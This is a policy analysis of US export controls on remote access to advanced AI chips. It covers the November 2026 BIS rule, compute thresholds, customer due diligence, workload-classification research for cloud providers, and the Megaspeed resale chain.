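A flag harms a lawful customer only if the provider then refuses or delays service. Small customers are at greater risk because their accounts may not earn enough to justify reviewing the flag. Suppose an account earns the provider $60 a year in profit and, after a flag, has a 5% chance of belonging to a restricted user. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty for an export violation was more than $370,000, or twice the value of the transaction if that was higher. If a violation had even a 1% chance of leading to that penalty, the expected fine would be about $185, which is more than the account's yearly profit. A provider that cared only about money would close the account, although the customer is 95% likely to be lawful.

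On the earlier assumptions about profits and fines, however, the provider would gain by accepting the Singapore company's $8.6 million contract unless the chance of a fine exceeded 15%. So a provider could refuse hundreds of harmless small customers and still accept the large one that worries officials most. Concern for its reputation would make a real company more careful about the large contract, but would give it little reason to reconsider the small customers it had refused.

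Small providers have a similar disadvantage. If setting up the checks costs $1 million, a company with 10,000 customers pays $100 per customer, while one with 10 million pays 10 cents, plus any added cost of its larger system. BIS considered excluding small firms but rejected the idea because attackers could then use them. It did propose letting American resellers adopt their supplier's programme. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) also studied a "consortium" through which providers might qualify together for the exemption. Sharing would lower the cost per firm, but if the common system wrongly flagged a customer, every member might refuse to serve it.

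False flags probably do not fall evenly on customers. Suppose a provider has 100,000 lawful customers, 5,000 of whom have Chinese names or Chinese-born founders, and its check wrongly flags 10% of that group but only about 0.5% of everyone else. The overall rate is about 1%, the same as if the check wrongly flagged 1% of each group, so the provider cannot see the disparity from that rate alone. The group makes up 5% of customers but receives about half of the roughly 1,000 false flags.

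A surname is very poor evidence of the facts that export rules depend on, such as where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Using it can also be illegal, because Section 1981, a civil-rights statute from 1866, gives everyone within US jurisdiction the same right to make contracts regardless of race. The Supreme Court has read the statute to cover ancestry and ethnic characteristics. Customers who sue must show that they would have got the contract if not for their race, which is difficult if the provider gave no reason. Most customers abroad cannot use the statute.

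In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay a $365,000 civil penalty after the Justice Department found that its export-compliance checks discriminated against some non-citizens. The company had required lawful permanent residents to show a foreign passport before they could start work, although the export rules generally treat them like citizens. The law in that case covers hiring, not sales, but a cloud provider could similarly ask customers for more than the export rules require if it confuses birthplace or citizenship with restricted status.

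### A few large customers

Much of the industry's case against the 2024 proposal depended on the number of customers providers would have to check, because the proposal covered everyone from AI developers to people with free trial accounts. Far fewer customers sign contracts for a thousand advanced chips. When a provider depends on one customer as heavily as Nscale did on Spring, its managers and lenders have strong reasons to learn who that customer is, and a few more hours spent checking its ownership would be a small expense by comparison.

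A provider also usually checks whether a large customer can pay. The credit file may contain financial accounts, the names of major investors and perhaps a parent company's guarantee, which help show who owns the customer. Cadence's credit staff, for example, had noticed the lack of information about CSCC. If credit staff reported such gaps to export-compliance staff, the provider could use checks it had already paid for to help screen customers.

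But a rich Chinese parent makes a subsidiary a better credit risk and a worse export risk. If the Singapore company offers to pay for all four months in advance, the credit department loses its main reason to investigate, although the same offer is a red flag for export staff. The credit check is therefore likely to be least thorough for a front company with plenty of cash.

Large customers may also have customers of their own. A provider with 20 large customers can examine each closely, but if three are resellers, thousands of people may be using its chips. i2Coalition observes that resellers guard their client lists because the company that owns the servers could use them to win the clients for itself. The 2024 proposal tried to address this by requiring foreign resellers to run identity programmes too, and American providers to drop those that did not.

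## How US rules came to cover rented computing power

Under the 2024 proposal, BIS would have learned more about who rents American computing power, but nobody would have needed a licence to rent it. Under the export rules then in force, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could usually still rent them in another country. BIS did not directly restrict such rentals until November 2026. The delay was partly due to a position BIS had adopted in 2009, when renting computers over the internet was a new business.

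### The cloud opinions

In its 2009 opinion, BIS treated renting out computing capacity as a service outside the EAR, except where § 744.6 applied to weapons work. But if a provider also sent customers non-public software or technical manuals, that would be an export subject to the EAR.

In the opinion, BIS also reasoned that a customer who downloads results gets the main benefit of the export, so the provider is not normally the exporter. A customer abroad could not be the exporter either, because the EAR's definition required a person in the United States. BIS was presumably thinking of results such as engineering calculations, but the same reasoning seems to apply to the weights of a model that a customer has trained on rented chips.

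BIS did have one restriction on remote use at the time. Some computers were exported without a licence on the condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, even remotely. BIS decided that this condition did not apply to a cloud that spread work over many machines if nobody could tell which machine a given user was on.

Two later opinions extended the 2009 reasoning. In 2011 BIS decided that a cloud provider needs no deemed-export licence for foreign IT administrators who maintain its systems, even if they can see customers' controlled technology. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) notes that BIS did not decide what would happen if the provider released such technology to other foreigners. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concerned customers who use software on an American server without downloading it. BIS concluded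 that no software is exported, because the customer sends in data and gets processed data back, but that technology might still be.

BIS wrote these opinions to answer particular companies' questions, not as a full set of rules for the cloud. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) nonetheless credits the 2014 opinion with allowing online software businesses to grow quickly, since they did not have to treat every customer's visit as a possible export. The opinions became awkward for the government after BIS began restricting shipments of advanced chips to China in 2022. Chinese companies could no longer receive the chips freely, but in most cases they could still log in to chips in the United States or a third country. The Institute for Security and Technology describes such remote access as "a path of least resistance"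 for restricted companies.

### Weapons work, and chips inside China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first tried to address the problem with existing rules. Its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), issued on 13 May, explained how the catch-all controls in part 744 could apply to AI training. A seller might need a licence to send chips to a data centre if the seller knows the data centre will train models for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A data centre that already has the chips might need a licence before starting such work, and so might a US person who supports the training.

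In all these situations, the licence requirement also depended on knowledge that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so the statement was narrow. A Norwegian data centre could train a customer-service chatbot for a company in Beijing without a licence, even if it knew who the customer was. The test is also hard to apply to general-purpose models, since the same weights can draft advertisements or sort intercepted messages, and the developer may not know who will use them when training starts. BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, even if the companies broke no rule.

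According to the statement, a data centre can make a "transfer (in-country)" without moving anything, because the EAR uses that term for a change in who uses an item or what it is used for. So a data centre that switches its chips from a German university to a Chinese AI developer may need a licence even though the chips stay in the same rack.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added conditions on remote use to its licensing of chip sales to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for exports from the United States of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to users in China and Macau, if applicants meet a long list of conditions. If the recipient plans to rent out the chips, the applicant must give BIS a list of intended remote users located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia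 or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The applicant must also verify that the recipient will not give military users or listed parties access to algorithms trained on the chips.

The seller has to get most of this information from the recipient, which has a strong incentive to provide a list with no restricted names. BIS can, however, check the names against its own intelligence and prosecute the recipient for a false list. The conditions applied only to applicants who wanted the more favourable review, so they did not affect chips in third countries. Oddly, the rule also meant that a company in Shanghai could now apply for H200s with some hope of success, while its subsidiary in Singapore still faced a presumption of denial for the same chips.

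### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress wanted to give BIS explicit power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. A new version passed the House on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Latham & Watkins reported in March that the bill was in the Senate Banking Committee, along with a companion bill from Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

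The House bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item that is under US jurisdiction and in a different location from the user, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The access can be "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent", which is considerably broader than the EAR's usual standard of knowledge. The bill does not itself impose a licence requirement, so BIS would have to decide which items, users and uses to control. It could choose a narrow rule for AI chips or a much wider one covering ordinary business software.

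American Action Forum objected that an earlier version of the bill would probably limit AI development in the United States as well as in rival countries. The worry is reasonable for a power that broad, because American companies also rely on foreign engineers and customers who log in from abroad. The damage would depend on the rule BIS wrote under the bill.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

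BIS issued an interim final rule without waiting for the Senate. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. It refers to AI as "super intelligence", following an executive order. The rule's new § 744.24 covers the listed AI chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the section leaves out high-bandwidth memory, which BIS lists in the same entry as the chips.

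The licence requirement still applies to the chips. Anyone who exports them, re-exports them from another country or transfers them within one needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply significant computing power to the companies the rule restricts. BIS did not have to declare that renting out computers is an export, so the 2009 opinion formally still stands. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the old exemption but does not entirely overturn it.

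The restriction applies to data centres anywhere abroad, but the customer or its ultimate parent must be headquartered in Macau or a country under an arms embargo. A data centre in Norway is therefore covered if it serves a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the restriction as covering data centres in the embargoed countries, but the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote "wherever located".

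§ 744.24 probably does not cover a data centre in Virginia. The EAR uses "transfer (in-country)" for changes of end use or end user within a foreign country, so chips that have never left the United States have been neither exported nor transferred. BIS's summary of the rule also refers to "overseas data centers". A Chinese company would therefore be freer to rent chips in Virginia than in Norway, unless the provider knew of weapons or military-intelligence work. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the Remote Access Security Act as aimed at computing power hosted in the United States, so the bill would still matter even with § 744.24 in force.

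The rule also applies after the chips are sold. Suppose a server company sells 5,000 chips to a British cloud provider that has no Chinese customers and no plans to find any. The seller needs no licence under § 744.24, because it doesn't know of any restricted use. A year later, the provider agrees to rent 1,000 of the chips to a subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer. The provider now needs a licence, because it is changing the end use. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies to whoever holds the chips at that point, even if they took no part in the original sale.

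The EAR normally exempts a foreign-made product if its controlled American content is below a set share, known as the *de minimis* level. A company that knows of a use restricted by § 744.24 cannot rely on that exemption. In that case, a server assembled in Taiwan with a few American chips is treated much like the chips alone.

BIS will review applications case by case, whereas it presumes denial when a Chinese-owned company applies to take delivery of advanced chips outside China. The difference makes some sense, because a data centre can end a rental but cannot retrieve chips it has sold. However, BIS has not yet made enough decisions public for providers to predict which rentals it will approve.

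### What the threshold allows

The threshold for "significant" computing power is 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so it takes 758 chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but the EAR does not use that figure. A provider that used the higher figure would wrongly conclude that it had reached the threshold at 379 chips.

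The H200 has more memory but the same processing speed, so it also takes 758 of them to reach the threshold. About 333 B200s reach it, and they would fill fewer than five of the 72-chip racks Nvidia sells for large data centres. As chips get faster, the threshold will cover smaller and smaller installations unless BIS raises it.

TPP can be converted into an amount of training computation for any chip. For a model trained with 16-bit numbers, dividing 12,000,000 trillion by 16 gives 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. Large training runs typically achieve about 40% of that peak, or 3 × 10^17. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a customer exactly at the threshold could therefore perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

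The usual comparison is 10^26 operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 AI order required developers to report training runs. The 90-day total is about 2% of that. At the same pace, reaching 10^26 would take more than ten years. A developer would need about 32,500 H100s to reach it in 90 days. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly double the speed, but even at the chips' full theoretical 8-bit speed, with no time lost, 758 H100s would reach only about 12% of 10^26 in 90 days.

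| Rented chips | Share of the threshold | Operations in 90 days (16-bit, 40% of peak) | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s | 100% | 2.3 × 10^24 | 10.6 years |
| 1,000 B200s, as in the Singapore company's request | 300% | 7.0 × 10^24 | 3.5 years |
| 2,304 B200s, as in Spring's contract with Nscale | 691% | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 years |

The threshold is still not trivial. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, its leading model of December 2024. It used H800s, a version of the H100 with the same processing speed for this kind of work. Training V3 on 758 of these chips would have taken about five months. A company can also adapt an existing model with far less computing power than it needs to train one from scratch. BIS said it aimed to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models, and several hundred chips can run a large model for a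 great many users.

So the threshold is too low if the aim is only to stop Chinese companies from training the most powerful new models abroad. It makes more sense if BIS also wants to limit the computing power they use to run and adapt models and to test new ideas. But it also covers a Chinese carmaker that rents 400 B200s in Germany to train a driver-assistance system. BIS could approve that rental, though the provider would first have to apply and wait.

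The threshold measures the computing power a data centre provides to restricted customers, not the size of the data centre. A site with 100,000 chips could rent 300 B200s to one Chinese company and stay below it, at 10.8 million TPP. Renting to several such customers is riskier. Two unrelated Chinese start-ups with 400 H100s each would use about 6.3 million TPP each, or 12.7 million together. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes an aggregate provided to "companies". A cautious provider would add up the computing power it rents to all its Chinese customers until BIS clarifies the rule.

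The 2026 rule also adds up computing power across "linked data centers", meaning sites that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider with ten linked sites therefore cannot avoid the threshold by giving a Chinese customer 100 B200s at each. Pooling machines now increases the computing power that is counted, whereas in 2009 BIS exempted clouds from an access restriction because their machines worked as a pool.

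A customer could still avoid the threshold by splitting an order among unconnected providers. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites well enough might make them count as linked. It would work much better for running copies of a finished model or many small experiments, which need little communication. No single provider would see the total, so each could truthfully conclude that its part was below the threshold.

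### A bright line with judgments attached

Much of § 744.24 works like a list-based control. The covered chips have classification numbers, the D:5 countries are listed, and the size test is a calculation. BIS no longer asks the provider to predict whether a model will help build a missile. A commercial chatbot for a company in Shenzhen can need a licence solely because of the model's size and where the company is headquartered.

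But several parts of the test still depend on judgment.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | How much judgment it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Are the chips covered? | Their classification numbers | Little |
| Is the computing power above 12,000,000 TPP? | Chip counts and network arrangements | Little, except for linked sites |
| Where is the customer's headquarters? | Registration papers and its real place of management | Usually little |
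| Where is its ultimate parent's headquarters? | Share registers, contracts and investigation | Sometimes a great deal |
| Did the exporter or data centre know? | What its staff had learned or deliberately avoided | A great deal |
| Is the work a commercial recommender system? | The customer's account and records of use | A great deal |

In 2009 a provider of rented computing power did not have to ask a customer's nationality. BIS now requires "robust due diligence" from chip exporters and data centres, which must find out whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls a customer, including through other companies.

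The provider must investigate more than the licence test covers. Suppose a Chinese citizen who lives in Shenzhen personally owns all the shares in a Singapore company that has real offices and managers in Singapore. The provider has to look for that ownership, but the rental might not need a licence under the wording of BIS's explanation, because an individual has no headquarters and the company has no parent company in China. A careful provider would probably still ask BIS, because the owner could be acting for a Chinese company.

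Exporters at the start of the supply chain have a harder task because they must judge their customers' customers. A server company selling to a cloud provider can ask whom the provider serves, but it usually can't inspect the contracts. BIS's knowledge standard protects a seller who made a serious effort to check and was deceived. It also makes violations difficult for the government to prove, as the scarcity of penalties based on end use alone suggests.

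Purpose matters under § 744.24 because of the exception for commercial recommender systems. Under the May 2025 statement, a provider who knew nothing about a model's purpose had no reason to apply for a licence. Section 744.24 requires a provider with a large Chinese customer to have a licence unless the customer's purpose fits the exception, so a provider who is unsure of the purpose now has reason to apply. BIS justified the exception by saying that recommenders "do not pose the same national security threat", but its reliability depends on how well providers can tell recommenders from language models.

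### Existing contracts and the dispute over the past

Data centres that were already serving the restricted companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence, ending on 17 February 2027. Those that don't get one "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to most AI data centres because they need new American chips every few years.

Spring's contract in Norway covers 2,304 B200s, which come to about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold. If Spring is a subsidiary of ByteDance, as the Financial Times reported, and still rents the chips, Nscale needs a licence to continue unless Spring uses them for a commercial recommender. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommenders and also develops language models, so Nscale could not tell whether it needs a licence just from knowing that ByteDance is the parent.

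BIS also made claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments in which Chinese companies used overseas chips remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". If some of those rentals were illegal when they began, the companies involved could face penalties for deals they believed were lawful.

Providers have good arguments against being penalised for offering remote access without a licence. The 2009 opinion put computing services outside the EAR, and the May 2025 statement tied AI training to weapons and military intelligence. Wiley states that before November 2026, US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence. Latham & Watkins quotes Senator McCormick as saying, when he introduced the companion bill in December 2025, that BIS had no authority to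 require a licence in such cases. McCormick was trying to tighten the law, so it would be strange to penalise a company for reading it as he did.

The government could answer that the opinions were about computing services and did not excuse an illegal export of the chips. BIS had required a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary. If someone built a data centre for such a subsidiary and it then used every chip, officials could argue that the subsidiary had been the end user all along. BIS also warned in the 2009 opinion that different facts might lead to different obligations.

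That argument seems plausible for a data centre built to order for a single Chinese tenant, but weak for an ordinary cloud with Chinese customers among many others. It also depends on what the exporter knew when it shipped the chips, possibly months before the tenant signed. BIS had presented its May 2026 guidance on Chinese subsidiaries as a restatement of existing law. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reported that Beijing criticised the guidance but that lawyers, like BIS, saw it mainly as a clarification. The lawyers' view lends little support to the claims about rentals, because the guidance concerned companies that took delivery of chips.

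The dispute could discourage providers from applying for licences, because an application would describe a rental that BIS may consider illegal from the start. Some providers may prefer to end the contract quietly before February, and BIS would then learn less about who had been using the chips.

### Objections to how the government made the rule

BIS issued the rule without publishing a draft for comment, so data centres, chip designers and foreign governments learned the threshold only days before it took effect. The Export Control Reform Act exempts such rules from the normal requirement for advance notice. The government has a practical reason to use the exemption, because a draft published in August would have given Chinese companies three months to sign contracts and train models before the restriction began. But comments might have shown BIS that it needed to explain how to count several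 customers together toward the threshold. Providers now have to comply while they wait for that explanation.

A more unusual objection is about who wrote the rule. According to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the work on it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Who wrote the rule does not affect whether it is sensible, and the Treasury has long used ownership tests in its sanctions work. But BIS will have to answer providers' questions, decide their applications and prove violations, and its staff may know less than usual about what the drafters meant.

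The rule's supporters think it was overdue. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Chairman John Moolenaar called it an important step towards closing loopholes that China had used for years. BIS similarly calls the control a "logical extension" of the existing one. If a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence to receive 1,000 chips in Singapore, it makes little sense to let it rent the same chips across the street without one. This argument is strong for large, long rentals, which give the customer most of the benefits of owning the chips.

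Making foreign companies enforce the restriction is harder to justify. A Malaysian data centre may have no American staff or offices, yet BIS expects it to investigate its customers and apply to Washington before changing how it uses its own machines. American officials have few ways to inspect its customer files without local help. BIS tries to compensate by pressuring governments, and has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. A host government that wants the investment and jobs from new data centres may still enforce the rules only as far as American officials can observe.

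## What a cloud provider can learn about a customer and its workload

The November 2026 rule assigns data centres outside the United States a job that researchers proposed for cloud providers several years earlier. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require providers to run know-your-customer checks on anyone renting more than a set amount of computing power, keep records, and report customers who looked risky. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) asked what else a provider could infer about a customer's work from data it already collects for billing. Both papers focused mainly on finding large training runs. A provider subject to § 744.24 must also find out who owns the customer, which it cannot learn from its machines.

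### Identity

Most evidence of identity comes from paperwork the provider needs anyway. An extract from the company register shows that the customer exists and lists who can sign for it. A payment from an account in the customer's name shows that a bank has accepted the customer as a client. If an unrelated company pays, the provider should ask why. The contract names technical and billing contacts whom the provider can call, and for a large rental the credit check should produce some financial statements.

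A company set up last month for a single deal can truthfully supply most of this. It will find it harder to show signs of an established business, such as staff, premises and earlier customers, so a visit to its office may reveal more than another certified document. Reporters who went to Megaspeed's Singapore office in October 2025 saw no signs of activity, according to Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. A year later, Soeriaatmadja (2026), in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, described a visit to the Jakarta building where Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary has its listed address. The subsidiary was not on the tenant list, and a receptionist said it worked from another company's office.

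Neither visit proves wrongdoing, since a company whose machines are in Malaysia may need little office space in Singapore. But a supplier about to ship several hundred million dollars' worth of servers could have made the same visits for the price of a flight and asked about what it found.

Once the rental starts, the provider can also see the IP addresses that the customer's staff log in from. An address in Shenzhen casts doubt on a customer's claim that it has no Chinese staff. Because users can easily disguise their location, an address in Singapore is only weak evidence that the user is there.

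### Ownership

How far a provider can trace a customer's owners depends on where the companies in the ownership chain are registered. In Britain, anyone can look up the people who hold more than 25% of a company or otherwise control it, although companies supply the information themselves. Singapore also requires companies to report their controllers, but only the authorities can see those entries, and the public sees just the shareholders and directors. The British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands do not give the general public access to owners' names. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to member states' ownership registers on privacy grounds. In March 2025, the US Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report their owners to it.

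For the Singapore company with a Cayman Islands parent, a provider could confirm from public records that the Cayman company holds the shares, but it would depend on the customer for the rest of the ownership chain. Commercial databases are quicker to search, but they draw heavily on the public registers and share many of their gaps. A provider with a large contract to offer can insist on a chart of the whole chain with documents for each level, much as a lender would. However, the provider will probably not notice if the chart leaves out a private agreement between the nominal owner and someone else.

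Loan records can reveal connections that don't appear in a share register. Many countries publish creditors' claims over a company's assets because other lenders need to know about them. Cheong and Liang report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, pledged computer and network equipment in June 2024 to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. Malaysian records still listed the arrangement as active in November 2026. Someone who checked only Speedmatrix's shareholders would have found Megaspeed and then a Singaporean owner, but not Alibaba.

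### What the machines reveal about the work

A provider takes many measurements of its machines in order to bill for, power, cool and repair them. The simplest are the number of chips and the hours they run, which together limit how much computation a customer can do, so a customer with 100 chips for a weekend cannot be training a leading language model.

Other measurements can help separate training from inference, which means running a finished model. In each training step, the chips run a batch of examples through the model, calculate how each weight should change, and combine their results so that every copy of the model stays the same. For a model with 70 billion weights, these results take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and the chips may have to combine them every few seconds for weeks. The provider sees this as heavy, regular traffic between machines. The customer also periodically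 saves the full state of the training run, which can take up about a terabyte for a model of that size.

During inference, each copy of the model can answer its own users without exchanging data with the other copies. Most long-distance traffic therefore runs between the data centre and the outside world, and it tends to be heaviest when users are awake.

Recommender systems often store very large tables of users and products, so the chips spend much of their time looking up entries and less on arithmetic. They also need a constant supply of new clicks and purchases, because what people bought yesterday affects what a shop should show them today. Language models, by contrast, train mostly on a fixed collection of text. Fifteen trillion word fragments, at four bytes each, take up only 60 terabytes, but training on them can keep thousands of chips busy for months.

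| Signal | Training a language model | Running a finished language model | Training a recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic between machines | Heavy and regular | Light between separate copies | Heavy, with many look-ups |
| Traffic with the outside | Little once the data has arrived | Constant, varying with demand | Steady arrival of new records |
| Power draw | High for weeks, with regular dips | Rises and falls with demand | Often lower, as chips wait for memory |
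| Storage | Very large saved copies at intervals | Mostly reading | Large tables and continual new data |

These are typical patterns, and some work falls between them. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the training run is inference. Some newer recommenders use the same basic design as language models. A provider could be fairly confident about a textbook case but have little idea what a customer is doing if it trains many kinds of models.

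*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report on monitoring AI treaties, warns against relying on the precision of the numbers a chip handles to tell training from inference. Inflection AI had already trained a large model partly with 8-bit numbers by 2023, so low precision, which people sometimes associate with inference, does not rule out training. The report describes watching whether the weights in memory change as more promising, since training keeps updating them. However, the provider would have to monitor the customer's memory, which is much more intrusive than reading an electricity meter.

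### Experiments on classifying workloads

Researchers first worked on this problem to run computers more efficiently. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) invited others to identify jobs on a research cluster from resource-use records, so that operators could spot programs running on unsuitable hardware. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier by Weiss and colleagues from the same year that distinguished AI workloads with ten different model architectures with 95% accuracy. This suggests that providers might be able to distinguish language models from recommenders, which also differ in architecture. But users of a research cluster have little reason to disguise their work, and a classifier trained on ten architectures may do badly on one it hasn't seen.

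*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) deals with customers who hide what they are running. Its dataset contains 152 workloads, of which 93 are training, 40 are inference and 19 involve no machine learning. The researchers disguised 59 of the training workloads as something else. They used only readings that Nvidia's chips always make available, so monitoring did not slow the customer's program.

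A classifier that labeled every one of those workloads "training" would be right 61% of the time, so 61% is the baseline for any accuracy claim. The mix of workloads is also very different from that of a real cloud, where disguised training is presumably rare, so most alarms there could be false.

More detailed measurements can slow a workload severely. The same study describes WAVE, a 2026 system by Xu and colleagues that identified types of inference workload with 87–93% accuracy from 24 detailed chip counters. Collecting the counter data added between 1,200% and 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours. No paying customer would accept that for a whole rental, but a provider might be able to sample a few seconds at a time.

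*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that such classifiers would have to keep up with changes in hardware, software and algorithms, and treats their reliability against customers who try to fool them as an unsolved problem. The 2026 experiment made progress on that problem, but it covered only 152 workloads, far fewer than a large cloud runs in a day.

Heim and colleagues suggest combining workload classification with the customer's own declaration and following up when the classifier is unsure. This seems the most practical use of classification today, because checking a declaration is easier than identifying a workload from scratch. For example, if a customer claims to be training a recommender but the chips have run at full capacity for two months with hardly any new data coming in, the provider can ask why.

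### The same training run can serve a shop or an army

A model trained to count vehicles in aerial photographs could help a supermarket chain see how full its rivals' car parks are, or help an army count lorries at an enemy depot. The chips, the traffic, the power draw and perhaps even the training data would be the same in both cases. Even a provider that broke its promises of confidentiality and read every file might not learn whether its customer was the supermarket or the army.

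This matters little for § 744.24, since even its recommender exception concerns a recognisable type of software. It matters a great deal for the older catch-alls, because any evidence so far of who will use the finished model is in the customer's contracts and emails. Even a classifier that identified language-model training with perfect accuracy would not help the provider find out who those users will be.

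### What the provider cannot see

Customers with trade secrets often encrypt their data and insist on contracts that bar the provider from looking at it. Encryption hides the content of traffic but usually not its volume or timing, so the provider can still see many of the signals described above. Confidential computing also protects data while a chip is processing it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that the same technology could let customers prove particular facts about a workload without revealing their code or data. A customer might use this to show that it is training a recommender, but could not use it to prove who will use the model in the future.

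In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets the whole machine and installs its own operating system, so the provider may be unable to run monitoring software on it. The provider still supplies the electricity and usually runs the network switches, where it can measure traffic. Many large AI customers normally rent bare-metal machines, so providers may see the least detail about the rentals that most worry officials.

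A provider also sees only the part of a workload that it hosts. Members of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology reasoned that if a customer could split a sensitive workload across roughly ten clusters, officials might have to set the monitoring threshold ten times lower to catch it. Applied to § 744.24, that would lower the threshold to 1.2 million TPP, or about 33 B200s, less than half of one 72-chip rack. Providers would then need to check many university laboratories and start-ups. To link the ten rentals, they would also have to compare payment details, identities and access times across accounts held mostly by lawful users. Some members thought a well-chosen threshold could still avoid affecting ordinary research.

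Seferis and Fist (2025) think that splitting a workload across providers is detectable if each provider can classify the work on its own machines, an argument the 2026 telemetry study takes up. Someone would still have to collect the results from each provider, and rival companies have good commercial reasons not to share customer data.

### Megaspeed and the resale chain

When a customer rents its cloud capacity to others, the provider runs programs for people it has never dealt with. Megaspeed, which BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026, is a well-documented example.

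Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming business. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that 7Road sold Megaspeed to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by its founder, Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. In November 2023 Huang's company sold Megaspeed to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Four days later Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner. Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 136,000 chips, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data.

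Reuters later reviewed records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest and cautions that the $13.3 billion total includes deposits, loans and overlapping entries. Some of the approvals show how the parts of the chain were connected.

| Supplier | Customer | What the entry covers | Recorded value |
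|---|---|---|---|
| Aivres, a California server maker | Speedmatrix | 2,248 servers with H200 chips | $547 million |
| Aivres | Speedmatrix | 249 GB300 modules, July 2025 | $804 million |
| YTL DC South, Malaysia | Megaspeed | 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity for seven years | $897 million |
| Megaspeed | Apex | 2,248 computing modules | $445 million |
| Megaspeed | Apex | 44,820 petaflops of extra capacity, due by February 2026 | $1.1 billion |

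Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers, and one of Apex's agreements covers 2,248 modules. The two largest Aivres and Apex entries in the table also match. Nvidia's GB300 rack holds 72 chips and performs about 180 petaflops, or 180 quadrillion operations a second, with 16-bit numbers. At 180 petaflops each, 249 racks come to exactly 44,820 petaflops. The modules also cost about $3.2 million each, roughly the price of a whole rack. Megaspeed therefore probably ordered these machines to serve Apex, although Reuters could not establish which transactions went ahead. Their combined performance is about 717 million TPP, some 60 times the threshold in § 744.24.

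The records may also explain how a company with so little cash could order so much. In March 2025 Megaspeed recorded a $2.12 billion refundable deposit from Apex for 615 modules. That is about $3.4 million per module, close to the price Speedmatrix agreed for a GB300 module four months later, so the deposit would in effect have financed the modules. Culper Research, a short-seller that stood to profit if Nvidia's shares fell, had alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba was funding Megaspeed's purchases through Apex.

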